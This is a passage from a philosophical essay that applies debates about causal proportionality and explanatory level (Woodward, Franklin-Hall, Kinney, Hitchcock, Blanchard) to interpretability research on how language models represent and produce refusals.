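Direction A makes both kinds of refusal four times as likely. Direction B makes one kind six times as likely and halves the probability of the other. Researchers who studied only A would therefore treat the two kinds as one behaviour, but they would separate them if they also studied B.

This reply saves the distinction but creates a new problem, because including more causes can only preserve more distinctions. At the end of a transformer, leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ is

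$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for the two tokens in the matrix that produces the logits. Unless the rows are identical, moving $h$ along $w_a - w_b$ changes the gap. If we take the whole final vector as the cause, the rule will therefore merge almost no tokens. What a cause can control gives us a useful grouping only after someone has chosen a narrower cause. That is no great difficulty for a researcher who wants to label a particular feature, but it doesn't tell us how to group behaviour when we haven't yet found its causes.

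*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016) discusses John Campbell's suggestion that explanations should use variables that we can currently manipulate. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on current technology. The rule for merging effects avoids this problem in principle, because it covers every possible setting of the cause. In practice, researchers can only test the settings they know how to produce, so a new steering method could lead them to split a behaviour that had looked unified.

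### The practical use of the explanation

Kinney and Watson instead group outcomes and causes by an agent's preferences. They merge two outcomes if the agent values them equally whatever the cause, which keeps an early death separate from a late one. They merge two values of the cause if both maximise expected utility or neither does. In their smoking example, they assign a utility to each combination of habit and age at death. Weighted by probability, these give an expected utility of about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboros and 1,729 for other brands. Neither kind of smoking maximises expected utility, so the two form one class.

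This seems right for someone deciding whether to smoke, but the rule is very crude because it sorts causes into only two classes, the best and the rest. If three settings of a model were worth 100, 99 and 0 to a developer, the rule would group the setting worth 99 with the one worth 0. That would be a serious mistake if the best setting later turned out to be unavailable.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo describe a more graded test, based on how much an agent would pay to learn the value of the cause before acting. Suppose an operator must decide whether to pass a user on to a human, and cares only whether the model will refuse. In the earlier invented model with four internal states, she would pay as much to learn that the state was either $x_1$ or $x_2$ as to learn which of the two it was. An editor predicting the wording of refusals would pay more for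 the exact state.

Woodward, replying to Kinney and Lombrozo, grants that people often make such trade-offs but doubts that there is one correct way to make them. If everyone weighs detail against simplicity differently, saying that they all maximise utility adds little. He also thinks that some coarse descriptions need no trade-off. For example, the temperature, pressure and volume of a dilute gas depend on one another almost regardless of where its molecules are, and this is true whatever anyone's preferences are.

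Kinney and Lombrozo point out that even "smoking causes lung cancer" is valuable because people want to prevent cancer. This explains well why we study one effect and not another, but it doesn't make the causes of cancer a matter of preference. Similarly, under Kinney and Watson's rules, whether two outcomes merge depends only on the agent's utilities, so experiments on a model can affect how we group the causes but not how we group its behaviours.

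Choosing how to group behaviour may be an advantage for safety research, because a developer can keep dangerous outputs separate from harmless ones whatever the experiments show. Practical interests are a good basis for deciding which behaviours to investigate, as long as researchers don't assume that each behaviour has its own mechanism.

### One variable with many effects

So far we have considered one behaviour at a time and looked for the cause that fits it. Hitchcock argues in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* that this can give us the wrong variables. He imagines hanging a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold only 20 pounds, and the picture falls. By the usual standard of proportionality, the cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, since its exact weight is too specific.

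Hitchcock divides the explanation into a fact and a rule:

$$W = 32, \qquad F = g(W)$$

where $W$ is the weight in pounds, $F$ is 1 if the picture falls, and $g$ is 1 for weights above 20 and 0 otherwise. The exact weight does no harm here, because the rule shows which differences in weight matter. The same variable can also help explain how much the picture costs to post, whether someone can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. A variable that recorded only "more than 20 pounds" would be too coarse for these other purposes. One fine variable with several rules is therefore better than a separate variable for every effect.

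Woodward agrees with much of this but doesn't think it defeats proportionality. He concludes that we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time. If a person can lift up to 50 pounds, a model of both falling and lifting needs more classes of weight than a model of falling alone: up to 20 pounds, from 20 to 50, and above 50. A model that includes postage needs a class for each pound if postage rises with every pound.

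Explaining two coarse behaviours of a language model together may require a very fine cause. In the invented model with four states, the classes $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3, x_4\}$ fitted refusal, while $\{x_1, x_4\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ fitted whether the reply began with "Sorry" or "Sure". To explain both behaviours, we have to distinguish all four states, just as we did for the exact token.

How far an activation lies along a direction is a variable, much like weight. Suppose a model adds a warning whenever this value is above 1 and refuses whenever it is above 3. Someone who studied only refusal might describe the direction as an on-off switch. Recording the value itself, with a separate threshold for each behaviour, would also explain the warnings and predict that lowering the value from 4 to 2 turns a refusal into an answer with a warning. Real directions do have several effects. Arditi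 and colleagues' "refusal direction" is named for only one of its effects, and removing it also made models less accurate on questions about common misconceptions.

A direction with many effects may still be the wrong variable, since it could combine two variables that varied together in the prompts used to find it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, could distinguish the effects of their harmfulness and refusal directions only when they measured a second behaviour besides refusal. Studying a family of behaviours can therefore reveal distinctions between variables that would be missed by studying only one.

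Researchers still have to choose the family of behaviours, but they can discover whether its members share a small set of causes. For the gas, once we know the temperature and volume, further facts about the molecules make almost no difference to the pressure. Woodward calls this kind of requirement conditional causal independence. A researcher could test for it in a language model by fixing a few internal variables that seem to explain refusals, warnings and partial answers, then changing the rest of the activations. If all three behaviours stayed nearly the same, those variables would be at a natural level for explaining the whole family. This would be better evidence that the grouping was discovered than finding one cause that fits one behaviour.

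### Whether a broader behaviour changes the subject

Suppose a researcher tries to explain why a reply began with "I can't" and finds only many small causes, but then finds a simple explanation of why the model refused. The second explanation is more general, but it explains the refusal rather than the opening words, so the researcher may only have switched questions rather than found a better explanation.

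This charge is correct, though incomplete. Proportionality compares causes of the same effect, so it can't rank explanations of different effects. When Franklin-Hall compares explanations of Sophie's peck, she changes only the description of the cause. She also notes that the usual versions of the example don't state the alternative to pecking, so she has to add "not pecking" before comparing the explanations.

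Franklin-Hall's main criticism is that interventionists accept almost any variable with at least two values. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" then matches "pecks" and "does not peck" as neatly as one with the values "red" and "not red". The same freedom extends to effects, so whether a reply begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" is as acceptable an effect as whether the model refuses. Franklin-Hall thinks that interventionists need some further limit on variables. She considers appealing to natural properties or to human interests, but finds neither convincing as it stands.

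Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the interventionists. He takes someone who asks for an explanation of the peck to be asking why the pigeon pecked when she might not have, so the obvious effect variable is whether she pecks. The question fixes the effect before we compare causes. On this approach, we can explain the model's refusal instead of its saying "I can't" if refusal was what we wanted to understand, but that doesn't give a better answer to the original question.

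The broader explanation may still be part of the narrower one. In the invented model, "I can't" is one of two ways to refuse, so

$$P(\text{I can't}) = P(\text{refuses}) \times P(\text{I can't} \mid \text{refuses})$$

In state $x_1$ this is 0.90 × 0.78, or about 0.70, and in state $x_2$ it is 0.90 × 0.22, or about 0.20. The cause of refusal explains why the first factor is high in both states, but we need a further cause to explain why the second factor differs. Explaining the refusal therefore answers only part of the original question.

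Blanchard also distinguishes explaining a single event from explaining a general pattern. He discusses a version of the Königsberg bridge problem, which asks whether someone can cross every bridge between several islands exactly once and return to the start. This is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges. That fact adequately explains why some systems of bridges have such a route and others don't. But if we ask why a particular system has no such route, Blanchard thinks we should also want to know which islands have an odd number of bridges.

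The same applies to a model that can refuse either because it registers harm or because it registers that it lacks an ability. "It registers some reason to refuse" may explain the general pattern well. Whether it also explains a single refusal well depends on how the two reasons are related. If they are mutually exclusive states, as in the earlier invented example, merging them is harmless on Blanchard's account, because moving the model from either state to one with no reason to refuse would prevent the refusal. If they can vary independently, merging them is misleading. When the model refuses to write a threatening letter only because it registers harm, a developer who tried to prevent the refusal by changing how the model represents its abilities would be changing the wrong variable.
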